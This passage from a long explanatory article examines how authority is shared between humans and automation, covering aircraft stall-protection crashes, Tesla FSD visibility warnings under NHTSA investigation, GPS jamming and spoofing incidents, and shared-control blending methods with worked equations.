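where the pitch angle is how far the nose points above the horizon. When the Lufthansa co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the pitch was 4.5 degrees and the aircraft was climbing at perhaps 0.7 degrees, so the true angle of attack was a little under 4 degrees. The frozen value of 4.5 was hardly suspicious. Less than a minute later, the nose was 3.5 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft was descending at about 5 degrees. The true angle was then under 2 degrees, and the reading was still 4.5. The protection's own mistake had produced the evidence against it.

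### Gazpromavia 9608

A Russian crew faced a similar error much closer to the ground. On 12 July 2024, a Gazpromavia Sukhoi Superjet 100 crashed on a flight to Moscow after maintenance at Lukhovitsy, killing the three crew members, the only people on board. Investigators finished their work in July 2025, according to the Interstate Aviation Committee's *RRJ-95LR-100 RA-89049 12.07.2024* (2024).

Mechanics had swapped the cover plates of the left and right angle-of-attack sensors, according to the translation of the final report's causes in AeroInside's *Gazpromavia SU95 near Moscow on Jul 12th 2024*. Both main air data systems therefore gave angles that were too high. Pitch and angle of attack should be about equal in level flight, but in level flight at about 5,000 feet the pitch was 5 to 6 degrees and the recorded angle of attack was 10 to 11. The error of about 5 degrees was therefore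 visible before the aircraft began to descend.

The crew had a different clue, a message about disagreeing airspeeds that appeared and disappeared about 20 times, although the speeds on their displays matched. When they selected a climb to 10,000 feet, the aircraft descended. The first officer pulled the sidestick, which disconnected the autopilot, and the captain took over and stopped the descent at 4,500 feet. He then announced that the airspeed was unreliable. FlightGlobal's *Wrongly-maintained Superjet’s behaviour misled crew before overspeed and fatal dive* reports that investigators believe the crew mistook the problem for an airspeed fault.

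The measured airspeed was correct and rising. Once it passed the limit of 308 knots, a second protection raised the nose and extended the speed brakes. The brakes reduced lift, so the aircraft needed a larger angle of attack to hold its height. The stall protection prevented this by moving the elevators nose-down, although the pilots were pulling the stick fully back. The last recorded values were an airspeed of 365 knots and a pitch of 25 degrees nose-down.

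The official investigation found that these two protections caused the descent by acting at the same time. It also found that the crew exceeded the speed limit because the aircraft was not responding as expected, and that the emergency checklist had no instructions for this failure. The manufacturer has since added instructions for it.

None of the premises for giving the machine priority held on this flight. The pilots were not about to stall the aircraft, the readings were false, and the crew had no known way to cancel the protection. But the crew also wrongly believed that the airspeed was unreliable, so giving them priority would have removed the false stall protection without correcting that belief.

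### Germanwings 9525

Chen and Shin cite Germanwings flight 9525 as an example of the danger of giving the human fixed priority. On 24 March 2015, the captain of the A320 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About ten minutes later, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

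The sensor readings were correct, and the co-pilot knew where the aircraft was, had plenty of time, and was capable of flying it. The argument for human priority failed only because he did not mean well. The stall protection did not intervene because a steady descent at normal speed is well within the aircraft's limits. The ground-proximity system sounded a warning but had no authority over the controls.

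The cockpit door also gave fixed priority to the person inside, who could block the emergency code entered from outside. Airliners have had reinforced doors since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the rule rested on the assumption that any danger would come from the cabin. European regulators responded by recommending that two people always be in the cockpit, which adds a second human without giving the machine more authority.

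### What a better rule would need to know

To avoid both kinds of error, a rule would first need evidence about the triggering reading from something other than the sensors that produced it. Comparing pitch with climb angle provides such evidence. This would have exposed the error on the Superjet, but it would have helped much less on the Lufthansa flight until the aircraft had started to descend.

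The rule would also need to account for what each command would do if the reading were true and if it were false. Lowering the nose prevents a stall in the first case and starts an unnecessary descent in the second, and the danger of that descent depends on height. A fixed priority that ignores height treats Lufthansa 1829, which lost about 4,000 feet and had 27,000 left, the same as the Superjet, which had only about 5,000 feet to begin with.

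Chen and Shin's system replaces fixed priority with this kind of comparison, leaving the driver as much freedom as safety allows. In more than 15,700 test cases involving rear-end collisions, it kept the car from carrying out incorrect commands 98% of the time. Rear-end collisions are a favourable case, however, because braking is usually safe when it is unclear what the car ahead is doing. No command is equally safe when it is unclear whether an aircraft is about to stall.

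Such a rule would depend only on whether the command leads to a crash, not on whether the human means well. For the first few minutes, the Germanwings descent looked like many others, and it was fatal because of the ground below. To intervene, a machine would need terrain data, the aircraft's position, and the last moment at which a climb would still clear the mountains. It would also have to distinguish such a descent from a landing. If it took its position from satellite navigation, spoofing could make it pull up from a normal approach or fail to pull up before a real mountain.

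## The human as the fallback when sensors fail

The redesigned MCAS on the 737 MAX switches itself off when its two sensors disagree, and the pilots fly on without it. Many other systems likewise hand the whole task of steering to a human, who is the fallback when the machine can no longer rely on its readings. This spares engineers the hardest part of the problem, because the machine only has to detect that something is wrong and the human works out the rest.

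A handover like this works as intended only if four things are true:

1. The machine notices that its readings have become unreliable.
2. It warns the human early enough.
3. The human has evidence that does not come from the unreliable readings.
4. The human can use that evidence to choose a safe command in the time left.

A human who is already watching the road or the instruments may notice the trouble without any warning, so a silent machine does not always mean a crash. The overall chance of a safe outcome is

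P(safe) = P(warning) × P(safe | warning) + P(no warning) × P(safe | no warning)

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a car warns its driver of 80% of sensor failures, and that the driver copes with 95% of the failures that come with a warning and 70% of those that don't. The outcome is then safe in 90% of failures. If the driver has stopped paying attention and copes with only 20% of the failures without a warning, the figure falls to 80%. Attentive drivers can therefore partly make up for poor warnings, but a car that usually drives well gives its driver little reason to stay attentive.

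### Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. When Tesla dropped radar and relied on cameras alone, it added software called a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and alert the driver.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating this software since October 2024. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to recognise common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or it alerted the driver only immediately before impact.

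Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. This is a common-mode failure, because the driving software and the software that is supposed to check it depend on the same cameras.

Tesla began to develop an update on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Its own analysis found that the update, had it been installed, may have affected three of the nine crashes, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

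Nine crashes among three million cars are weak evidence of how often the warnings fail. A driver who gets a timely alert and takes over leaves no crash report, so the sample contains only handovers that went wrong. NHTSA also believes that such crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying them uniformly.

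In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. Several of those in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) concern whether a driver gets enough warning. The agency asks how long the software takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert the system disengages. It also asks for any research Tesla has on drivers' reaction times.

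NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requested any tests of how this affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene. It asked what Tesla had done to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the software miss more real problems. In any detector, reducing false detections conflicts with catching real problems, but drivers who get many false warnings may stop reacting to them.

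Based on the circumstances of the nine crashes, the agency suggests that the drivers may not have known that conditions had become too difficult for FSD, or that they were responsible for preventing a collision. In its letter, the agency quotes 15 public statements about FSD and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. One is Elon Musk's remark that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", a reply to a post that said the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes that has less reason to watch the road more closely in fog.

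Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one for a full list of driver alerts, but not for the question about the missing chime (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). By early December 2026, there had been no recall and the investigation was still open.

### How much warning a driver needs

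Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s towards a stopped lorry that its software has not detected. If the driver takes t seconds to take over and then brakes at a, the warning has to come at least this long before the car would reach the lorry:

lead time = t + v ÷ (2a)

With hard braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road, the second term is about 1.6 seconds. The rest depends on the driver.

| Time to take over | Lead time needed | Distance to the lorry at the warning |
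|---|---|---|
| 1.9 s | 3.5 s | 87 m |
| 2.6 s | 4.2 s | 104 m |
| 5 s | 6.6 s | 164 m |
| 10 s | 11.6 s | 289 m |
| 25.7 s | 27.3 s | 682 m |

The 2.6 seconds is Chen and Shin's allowance for an urgent reaction. The first and last rows are the extremes that Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, in which 26 people in a driving simulator took back control on request. They were in no danger and could take their time, so the 25.7 seconds does not show how quickly a driver would react in an emergency. The range does show how much people vary, and a designer has to allow for slow drivers as well as average ones.

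Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, gave 32 drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle. With five seconds, drivers decided sooner, but their decisions were generally worse. Drivers also need time to steady their steering after they take over. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that this took around 35 to 40 seconds, whether the automation switched off at a regular interval or because the driver had been looking away. After the first 10 seconds or so, steering was steadier if the handover had been predictable.

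The form of the warning matters too. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that people took over sooner after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request. This suggests that drivers will react more slowly to a yellow message without a chime, although the studies did not test Tesla's alert. If the old chime went off so often that drivers ignored it, the change may have done little harm. The agency presumably hopes to learn from Tesla's documents whether that was the case.

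In fog, a warning given only when the car detects an obstacle can come too late. Suppose visibility is 80 metres. An alert driver who takes 2.6 seconds to react needs 104 metres to stop from 25 m/s, and so will hit a stopped lorry however promptly the car reports it. To stop within 80 metres, the car must be going no faster than about 20.6 m/s (74 km/h) when the lorry comes into view. The car therefore has to warn the driver about the fog itself, and it should probably slow down as it does so. NHTSA also asked Tesla about any braking or steering that the car does at or before disengagement.

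### Failures without a warning

If the automation doesn't detect its own error, the driver has to. Manufacturers of supervised systems try to ensure this by checking that drivers keep their eyes on the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested whether that is enough, using three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The participants supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond to it.

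Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers in one comparison, or 28%, hit the object while looking at it, despite explicit instructions about the system's limits. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. With 76 people, the true share could be from about 19% to 39%, and a rubbish bag is less alarming than a lorry. But the result undermines the idea that drivers will intervene if they are watching the road.

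Small errors are harder still for a driver to notice. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) made a simulated car's steering go wrong by different amounts without any alert. Drivers responded later when the error was mild, and their response times also depended on how much else they had to think about. A model based on these results predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. This matters for spoofing because an attacker who shifts a car's position slowly enough to escape the detector also gives the driver a slow, mild error. Even a driver watching the lane markings may catch it only after the car has left the lane.

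Unlike these participants, a driver may be asleep when needed. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla entered a closed stretch of motorway in Fairfield, California, and struck a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two police officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the driver reportedly told investigators that FSD was engaged and that the driver had been asleep, though investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. Tesla monitors drivers with a cabin camera, but its owner's manual warns that this monitoring does not activate when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Many drivers put on sunglasses in low sun, which can also blind the cameras that watch the road.

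### Checking a drone's position by eye

A driver can compare the car's behaviour with the road, but the operator of a distant drone has only what the drone sends back. If the drone's satellite position is false, its position on the operator's map is false too. The operator can check the map against the camera picture, which is a separate source. If the map puts the drone over a river and the picture shows a car park, one of them must be wrong.

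Missy Cummings, Miroslav Pajic and their colleagues at Duke University studied how well this works. In their simulated control station, a volunteer supervised several drones, some of which had come under attack, and could check a drone by comparing its camera view with the map around its reported position. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues from that group report in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (2019) that landscape features helped predict whether an operator would judge correctly. They used such predictions to calculate when and where the system should ask the operator to check, assuming that an attacker was feeding the drone false positions designed to escape detection.

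The camera's field of view partly explains this. A drone at a height of 100 metres with a 60-degree field of view sees a strip of ground about 115 metres wide. A position error of 100 metres replaces almost the whole scene, but an error of 10 metres shifts it by less than a tenth of the picture's width, which an operator would probably miss. Over open sea or a forest, even a large error may change nothing visible.

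Human judgement is also most useful as a second opinion after an automatic detector has raised an alarm. Suppose an operator judges correctly 80% of the time, whether or not the position is false, and one position in 100 is false. (The 80% is an illustration, not the Duke group's result.) If the operator reports a mismatch, the probability of spoofing rises from 1% to only about 4%, because mistaken reports about good positions far outnumber correct reports about bad ones. If a detector has already raised the probability to 50%, the same report raises it to 80%, and a second mismatch, found in an independent check over different ground, raises it to 94%. Asking the operator to confirm every position would be tedious and would produce mostly false alarms.

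An attacker who can also falsify the video removes this protection, but that attack is harder because the false video would have to match the false map at every moment.

### Airline pilots facing false instruments

Airline pilots train for instrument failures throughout their careers, and that training might also help them against deliberate interference. In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) invited 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 to fly in a simulator while false signals affected three systems: one that warns of collisions with other aircraft, one that warns of nearby terrain, and one that guides the aircraft down to the runway by radio.

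The false signals led to abandoned approaches, unnecessary avoidance manoeuvres and diversions to other airports. Most of these responses are cautious. A pilot who distrusts the runway guidance and climbs away for another attempt loses time and fuel but keeps the aircraft safe. It is more worrying that, for each of the three systems, at least a third of the pilots switched the affected system off entirely.

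Switching the system off was reasonable in the simulator, because it was giving false information. But once a collision or terrain warning is off, it can't alert the pilot to a real aircraft or mountain later. Fault training probably encourages the habit, since a broken unit usually stays broken and a pilot loses little by isolating it. An attack, however, may last only while the aircraft is near the transmitter. Of the 30 pilots, 28 thought specific simulator training for such attacks could be valuable.

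Pilots also have more evidence for checking some of the three systems than others. They can check the guidance to a runway against their altitude and distance from the airport. In cloud, a warning about another aircraft is much harder to check, and they have little time to do it.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft had three sets, but the ice affected more than one, so this was another common-mode failure. The computers detected that the speeds disagreed, disconnected the autopilot and sounded an alarm. They also reverted to simpler control rules, without the protection that normally prevents a stall. The captain was on a rest break, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

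The automation detected the problem and signalled it at once. According to the final report by the BEA, the French investigators, the speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The aircraft would have stayed in steady cruise if the pilots had kept the nose and the thrust roughly where they were. Instead, the co-pilot who was flying raised the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It fell into the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, and everyone on board died.

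The pilots' displays still showed pitch (the angle of the nose to the horizon), engine thrust and altitude, which did not depend on the frozen probes. The procedure for unreliable airspeed consists largely of setting a known pitch and thrust, but neither co-pilot called for it. The BEA found that they had never trained for this procedure, or for flying by hand, at high altitude. The autopilot had always done that flying, so they took over a task they had hardly practised, at night and when the displays were most confusing.

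Some of the warnings made things worse. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. It then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the computers reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, the right response, the speed rose, the computers accepted the readings again and the warning came back, and raising the nose silenced it. The display bars that suggest where to point the nose also disappeared and returned several times, and at some moments they indicated a climb.

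Before this crash, there had been more than a dozen cases, later examined by the BEA, in which similar aircraft lost their speed readings in cruise. Those crews kept control, and apart from a few deliberate descents, their altitude stayed within about 1,000 feet. Like the crew in this crash, many of them did not follow the procedure exactly. They mostly seem to have done very little until the speeds came back, which in steady cruise is close to the best response. A fallback that usually works can still fail badly when a crew's first reaction is wrong, as it was in this crash, where the automation had also withdrawn the one protection that would have limited the damage.

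### A night flight in New Mexico

A more recent crash shows how hard it can be to tell which part of a handover failed, or whether it failed at all. On 14 May 2026, a twin-engined Beech C90 took off from Roswell, New Mexico, shortly before midnight to collect a patient from the mountain town of Ruidoso. Two pilots and two flight nurses were on board. The US military was jamming GPS in the area as part of a test. The crew's briefing material included a notice that GPS might be unavailable at 10,000 feet within 240 nautical miles of the test site.

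According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), a controller told the crew eight minutes after take-off that they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. The pilot answered that the aircraft had lost GPS and asked for a heading. The controller gave one and asked the operations supervisor to have the military stop. The pilot first requested a GPS approach, then changed to one that follows radio beams from the ground. Pilots of three other aircraft also reported losing GPS, and one needed help identifying a ground-based navigation aid.

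The supervisor reached the military at about 00:05. The aircraft's position broadcasts had been arriving only about once a minute, but from 00:07:34 they again arrived every two or three seconds, so GPS had apparently returned. Half a minute later the crew reported that they could see Ruidoso, about 31 miles away, and could continue visually, and the controller cleared them for a visual approach. At about 00:10 the supervisor told the military that it could resume jamming, and the gaps in the broadcasts came back. The aircraft began its descent at about the same time. The Capitan Mountains lay between it and the airport, and at 00:15 it hit them about 230 feet below a radio station near the summit, killing all four people aboard. According to the notice, the jamming was due to end for the night 14 minutes after the crash.

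The NTSB has not named a cause, and its final report is due in 2027. The crash started a fire that burned more than 31,000 acres and, according to the Office of Rep. Vasquez (2026), delayed the investigation and the recovery of evidence. In its safety bulletin *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), the U.S. Department of the Interior told federal aviation staff that the jamming "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of navigation. It is plausible that jamming contributed to the loss of GPS, which the pilot reported, but it is not known whether the loss of GPS contributed to the crash.

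John Cox, a retired airline pilot quoted in ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026), argues that losing GPS should not cause a crash and that something else must have contributed. His doubt is reasonable because the crew had been told about the jamming in advance, a controller was giving them headings, and the airport had a ground-based landing system. Cox also asks why a pilot who could see the runway would fly into a mountain.

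The last point is weaker than it sounds, because the crew reported seeing Ruidoso, a lit town, but did not mention the runway or the mountains. There was no moon, and on a clear night a town's lights can be visible for dozens of miles while an unlit ridge nearby can't be seen. Seeing the destination is therefore poor evidence that the route is free of obstacles. A visual approach also makes the crew responsible for avoiding obstacles, which the controller had partly been doing by assigning headings. This would explain the crash without any fault in the aircraft, but so far it is only a possible explanation.

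The ground-based alternative may not have been fully available either. Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB*, a summary for the aviation site AVweb, that the airport's automated weather station was out of service and that both published instrument approaches require a local altimeter setting. Without that setting, the crew was not authorised to use them. The jamming had removed one means of finding the runway and the broken weather station had put the other in doubt, which left the crew to find it by sight. If the choice of a visual approach turns out to have mattered, the investigators will have to ask how far these two separate problems pushed the crew towards it.

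### Terrain warnings and lost trust

Most GPS interference comes from armed forces trying to stop drones and missiles, and airliners happen to fly through it. Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks the incidents, told Hunt in an April 2026 interview for CNN that about 900 flights a day are affected (*How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*). The worst regions are the Middle East, the Black Sea and the Baltic. Finland's transport agency received 1,704 reports in 2025 and 421 in the first two months of 2026, about one and a half times the previous year's rate.

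Spoofing can cause false terrain warnings because the warning system looks up the aircraft's position on a stored map of the ground. If the position is wrong, the system may compare the aircraft's height with a mountain somewhere else and instruct the pilots to pull up. Some pilots switch the function off to silence the warnings. Ron Hay, the president of the international federation of pilots' associations, told Hunt that colleagues encounter this regularly and that the real danger is that it is becoming normal. The US Federal Aviation Administration warns of the same thing in a 2026 guide for airlines and pilots, which says that once trust in cockpit systems is lost, "it can be difficult to regain."

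Ignoring terrain warnings is a bad habit even where most are false. If a crew hears 50 false warnings for every real one, each warning has only about a 2% chance of being real. But pulling up needlessly wastes some fuel and frays some nerves, while failing to pull up before a real mountain destroys the aircraft, so obeying is still clearly right unless the crew has other evidence that the warning is false. Crews often have such evidence. An airliner at 37,000 feet is above every mountain on Earth, and the pilots can confirm their altitude with an altimeter that works from air pressure, so they can safely dismiss a terrain warning there. They can't do that during a night approach between mountains, and if they have already dismissed 50 warnings in cruise, they may well hesitate over a real one.

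People who fly through interference every week reply that trained crews can cope. Aleksi Kuosmanen, the chief flight instructor at Finnair, says that most of the airline's southbound flights from Helsinki meet jamming or spoofing, which he calls a daily nuisance. It takes up a fair amount of the pilots' attention, but they are used to it and can navigate by other means, such as motion sensors and radio beacons on the ground. Although Hay is concerned about the alarms, he regards the interference as an operational headache and not something passengers need to fear. Figuet considers the risk manageable. The record so far supports them, with hundreds of affected flights a day and very few accidents that anyone has connected with GPS interference.

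Flights that lose GPS have a good record when they have something else to navigate by. Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 until the airport had improved its ground-based landing systems. On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines crew lost GPS near Grozny in Russia and reported "pull up" warnings. Fog made it difficult to land using beacons, and the crew turned back after two failed attempts. The aircraft later lost its main controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia's president has said that Russian air-defence missiles were responsible, so the interference was not the primary cause. But Figuet argues that without it the crew could have landed as planned, and Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation thinks the aircraft would very probably have been on the ground an hour earlier.

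European authorities published an action plan in March 2026 that includes standard phrases for reporting interference to controllers and, in the longer term, arrangements for getting timely information from the military. In New Mexico, regular position broadcasts returned a little over six minutes after the controller asked for the jamming to stop. The crew spent most of that time flying north in the dark on a heading they had been given.

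## Blending human and machine commands

In a takeover, all the authority changes hands at once. Blending avoids the jump by letting both commands reach the controls all the time:

u = a·u_human + (1 − a)·u_machine

The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the human's share of the authority. With the earlier steering commands of 10 degrees left from the human and 4 from the machine, equal weights gave 7 degrees, and a = 0.25 gives 5.5. The weight can change at every time step, so authority can shift gradually between the human and the machine.

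### What sets the weight

In 2013, the roboticists Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa popularised one way to set the weight, which is to base it on how confident the machine is about the human's goal. Suppose someone uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two bottles. The program compares the movements so far with the path to each bottle and estimates which one the person wants. If the estimate is 50% for each bottle, the program should not intervene, but if it is 95% for one of them, the program can do most of the steering.

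Later designs use other quantities. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) lists the operator's workload, trust in the machine, and whether the two currently agree or conflict. The survey by Hagenow and colleagues includes a method with a separate weight for each direction of movement, and another that returns authority to the human as the robot's vision gets worse. *A Shared Autonomy Architecture* (Sang, Norris and colleagues, 2026) combines human and environmental factors, and uses fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, to make the choice less sensitive to noise.

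### Two safe commands, one collision

Suppose a car must steer at least 5 degrees to either side to miss an obstacle straight ahead. The driver steers 10 degrees left and the machine 10 degrees right. With equal weights, the car goes straight and hits the obstacle. It hits the obstacle with any weight between 0.25 and 0.75, although either command alone would have been safe.

An average always lies between the two commands, and here the dangerous commands lie in the middle. Braking behind a slower car is different because, in the running example, any braking of 1.7 m/s² or more prevents the collision. If both the driver and the machine brake at least that hard, every blend of their commands will too.

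*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes a proof that blending can turn two safe commands into a collision, and adds that it can be very hard to predict when this will happen. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) describes a program that found such cases. It varied the positions of objects and the movements of a simulated user to make a robot arm fail in as many different ways as possible. Blending caused collisions even when the user steered almost perfectly, because the user and the robot had chosen opposite sides of an obstacle. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also reproduced some of these failures on a real arm controlled with a joystick.

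The obvious fix is a guard that ignores the human's command when it looks unsafe, but a guard can also block reasonable commands. Trautman gives the example of a driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly believes a crash is coming, and jerks the wheel. Switching would give this driver full control, and plain blending would carry out part of the swerve, while a guard would block it. When the same car has to merge into heavy traffic, however, the machine may find no gap it rates as safe enough. If the driver sees another motorist making room and steers towards the gap, the guard rejects the command and the car stays where it is.

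Trautman proposes instead keeping several possible paths for the human, the machine and the surrounding traffic, and choosing the most probable combination. If the machine rates passing on the right as slightly better but the driver is clearly going left, the car passes on the left. He concludes that blending is unfit for assisted driving. His driving cases don't support so broad a conclusion. They are thought experiments, and a car keeping its lane on an open motorway seldom has two separate routes to choose from. Fontaine and Nikolaidis note that people prefer blending in simple tasks because it gives them more control.

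Both the guard and the alternative also depend on data about where the obstacles are. If spoofed sensor readings show a false obstacle in the driver's path, a guard will discard a good command.

### Capacity for manoeuvre

Authority can also depend on how close the aircraft is to the limits of its controls. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, object that today's autopilots switch themselves off once they can no longer cope, which may bring the pilot back at the worst possible time. They propose an earlier signal, the capacity for manoeuvre, which is the part of a control surface's range that is still unused:

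c = 1 − |u| ÷ u_max

If an elevator can move 20 degrees and the autopilot is already using 15, the remaining capacity is 5/20, or 0.25. At zero, the autopilot cannot move the elevator further to counter a disturbance.

In the handover variant, a program tracks how fast this capacity changes. When the smoothed rate differs from its normal average by more than three standard deviations, the pilot takes over. Eraslan and colleagues tested this with 15 people, one of them a pilot, who used a joystick to keep a dot inside a moving circle on a screen. After 50 seconds of automatic flight, the simulated aircraft abruptly became slow to respond. At one of three times after that, a sound signaled the participants to take over. The last row of the table comes from a simulation without a human.

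| When the alarm sounded | Tracking error | Rise in error around the change |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 354 | 82 |
| When the capacity trigger fired, after 1.1 s | 348 | 26 |
| Late, after 5.5 s | 383 | 216 |
| Never (autopilot alone) | 478 | not reported |

The difference between 348 and 354 is well within the statistical error, so waiting for the trigger did not make the tracking more accurate than an immediate alarm. It did make the transfer smoother, but that advantage disappeared in a second test with a milder change and only three participants. The results are good evidence against a late handover and weaker evidence for this particular trigger. The participants also reacted to a sound, whereas a pilot in this design is supposed to watch the capacity.

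In the supervisory variant, the autopilot keeps flying and the pilot adjusts a setting μ that holds the controls back from their limits. The outer quarter of the range serves as a buffer. When the autopilot asks for more than the edge of the buffer, the command becomes

u = (u_autopilot + μ·u_edge) ÷ (1 + μ)

This method is also a blend, but it combines the autopilot's command with a limit. For an elevator limited to 20 degrees, the buffer begins at 15 degrees. If the autopilot commands 19 degrees, a setting of 1 gives 17 degrees and a setting of 3 gives 16. A higher setting preserves more capacity but makes the aircraft follow its planned path less closely, and the pilot has to balance the two.

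Ten people from the first experiment tried this on a simulated F-16 whose controls fell to 20% of their normal effectiveness and later to 15%. On a scale where 1 is the desired capacity, they kept an average of 1.21, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 for three autopilots without human help. The aircraft also held its altitude and speed far better with human help.

The human contribution is hard to separate, however. During training, the participants had learned the best setting for each single failure, and a coloured line on the screen showed them how severe each failure was. Software also gave the autopilot a further estimate of the severity, although the design assigns that job to the pilot. When Eraslan and colleagues reran the flights without this estimate, the capacity was still 1.16. The comparison included a similar autopilot with μ fixed at 50, but the participants could only choose values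 from 1 to 20, so a fixed value in that range might have done better than 50.

None of these failures involved a false sensor reading. Capacity has an advantage when readings are false because the program calculates it from the commands, without needing speed or position. But an autopilot that follows a false reading may use very little of its range. In the first experiment, the autopilot alone kept more capacity than any human participant but had the worst tracking error, which Eraslan and colleagues attribute to its failure to use the controls effectively. A slow drift in the position reading would probably not set off the trigger.

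### How a false reading changes the weight

In a blend, a false reading can do damage in two places. It can change the machine's command, and it can change the weight. If primes mark the values that result from the false reading, the error in the final command is

u′ − u = (1 − a′)(u′_machine − u_machine) + (a′ − a)(u_human − u_machine)

The first term is the error in the machine's command, reduced by the human's share of control. The second comes from the wrong weight, and it is zero when the human and the machine agree. A wrong weight therefore matters most when they disagree.

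In the running example, the true time to collision is 3 seconds. Suppose the driver has full authority at 6 seconds or more, the machine has full authority at 2 seconds or less, and the weight changes evenly in between. The driver is not braking, and the machine's command is to brake at 4 m/s². The table keeps that command constant to show the effect of the weight alone.

| Reported speed of the car ahead | Time to collision | Driver's weight | Braking |
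|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (the truth) | 3.0 s | 0.25 | 3.0 m/s² |
| 15.5 m/s | 3.2 s | 0.29 | 2.8 m/s² |
| 20 m/s | 6.0 s | 1 | none |
| 10 m/s | 2.0 s | 0 | 4.0 m/s² |

Blending handles the small error well, since the braking hardly changes, but it handles the large errors poorly. A report of 20 m/s gives all the authority to a driver who has not noticed the danger, without alerting the driver to the change. A report of 10 m/s removes all of the driver's authority.

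A weight that depends on the quality of the readings, such as the one that responds to poor vision, addresses part of this problem. It should work in fog if the software detects the fog. But spoofed data can be perfectly clear, in which case the weight may leave the machine in control. Tolerance of noise, which Sang and colleagues aim for, is also of limited use against a constant false value.

### Safety drift

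The robot arm in Fontaine and Nikolaidis's tests could also fail without a false reading. They also examined a method that treats the user's input as evidence about the goal. It avoided the collisions, but when two bottles stood one behind the other and the user wanted the far one, the arm stopped at the near one. The arm's own movement toward the near bottle increased the program's confidence that this was the goal, and the user would have had to push the joystick hard to move the arm away from it.

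Uzun and Yildiz describe a similar loop in aircraft, which they call safety drift. Their designs limit the machine's assistance by its effect on the pilot's workload, defined as

w = y² + ẏ²

where y is the pilot's command and ẏ is how fast it changes. The workload has to stay between a lower and an upper limit. In their earlier method, published in 2025, the program calculated these limits from the aircraft's current state. If the assistance is faulty, it changes how the aircraft flies and how hard the pilot has to work, and the limits move along with the disturbed flight. The program then continues to permit the assistance that caused the disturbance.

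As a simplified example, suppose assistance may raise the workload by at most 10% above its present level. Ten such increases in a row would make the workload about 2.6 times as high. The slow drift in a position reading got past the residual test in the same way, through small changes that each stayed within the limit. If the 10% is instead measured from the workload without assistance, the total increase can never exceed 10%.

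The remedy is to anchor the limits to a flight without assistance. When the assistance comes on, the program starts a simulation of the same pilot and aircraft, in the same state and with the same target, but with no help from the machine. It calculates the workload limits from this baseline. If x is the state of the real aircraft, x̄ that of the baseline, r the target and y_a the assistance, then

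ẋ = A x + B y_a + B_r r

x̄̇ = A x̄ + B_r r

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the deviation e = x − x̄ that the assistance has caused:

ė = A e + B y_a

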